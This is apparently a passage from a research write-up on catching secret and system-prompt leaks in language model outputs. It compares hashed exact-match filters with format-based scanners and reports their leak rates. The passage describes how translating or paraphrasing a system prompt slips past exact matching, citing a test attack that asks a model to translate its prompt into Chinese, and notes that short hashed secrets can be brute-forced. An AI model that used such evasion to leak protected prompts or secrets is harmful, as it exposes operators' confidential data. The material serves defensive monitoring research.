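If the operator has a list of the secrets, searching each output for them is simpler and more reliable than using T² or SPE. Panebianco and colleagues say that a complete list of sensitive details would allow a plain filter, but detection is hard because operators only have examples. Similarly, a developer can check outputs against the original training documents, but a customer usually cannot.

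PRISM includes a filter of this kind. It splits each registered secret into overlapping eight-character pieces and stores a hash of each piece (a fixed code that is hard to reverse), so it does not have to store the secret. It then hashes the pieces of every output and looks for matches. The operator still has to guard the list of hashes, because eight letters and digits have about 2 × 10¹⁴ combinations, which a fast graphics card can try within hours.

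Tapwal and colleagues counted a leak only if the output contained an exact copy of a secret. If all 40 secrets were on the list, the filter alone could have stopped every leak of at least eight characters. PRISM's leak rate of zero is therefore weak evidence that its other signals help prevent leaks.

Tools that look for typical formats instead of particular secrets did much worse. Secrets still leaked in 64.2 percent of tasks with TruffleHog and 43.3 percent with detect-secrets. Detect-secrets reduced the average number of leaked copies per task from 11.52 to 0.45, but one remaining copy is enough to expose a password.

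Exact matching suits passwords better than prose. Eight characters of a system prompt may spell a common word that appears in thousands of harmless answers, so the operator has to match longer passages. A paraphrase or translation avoids such a match, and one of the attacks in LeakGauge's tests asks the model to translate its prompt into Chinese. To catch these leaks, the operator could use a multilingual embedding model to compare the output with the protected text. This measures how close the output is to the secret, whereas T² and SPE measure how far it is from normal and may miss a leak that looks normal.
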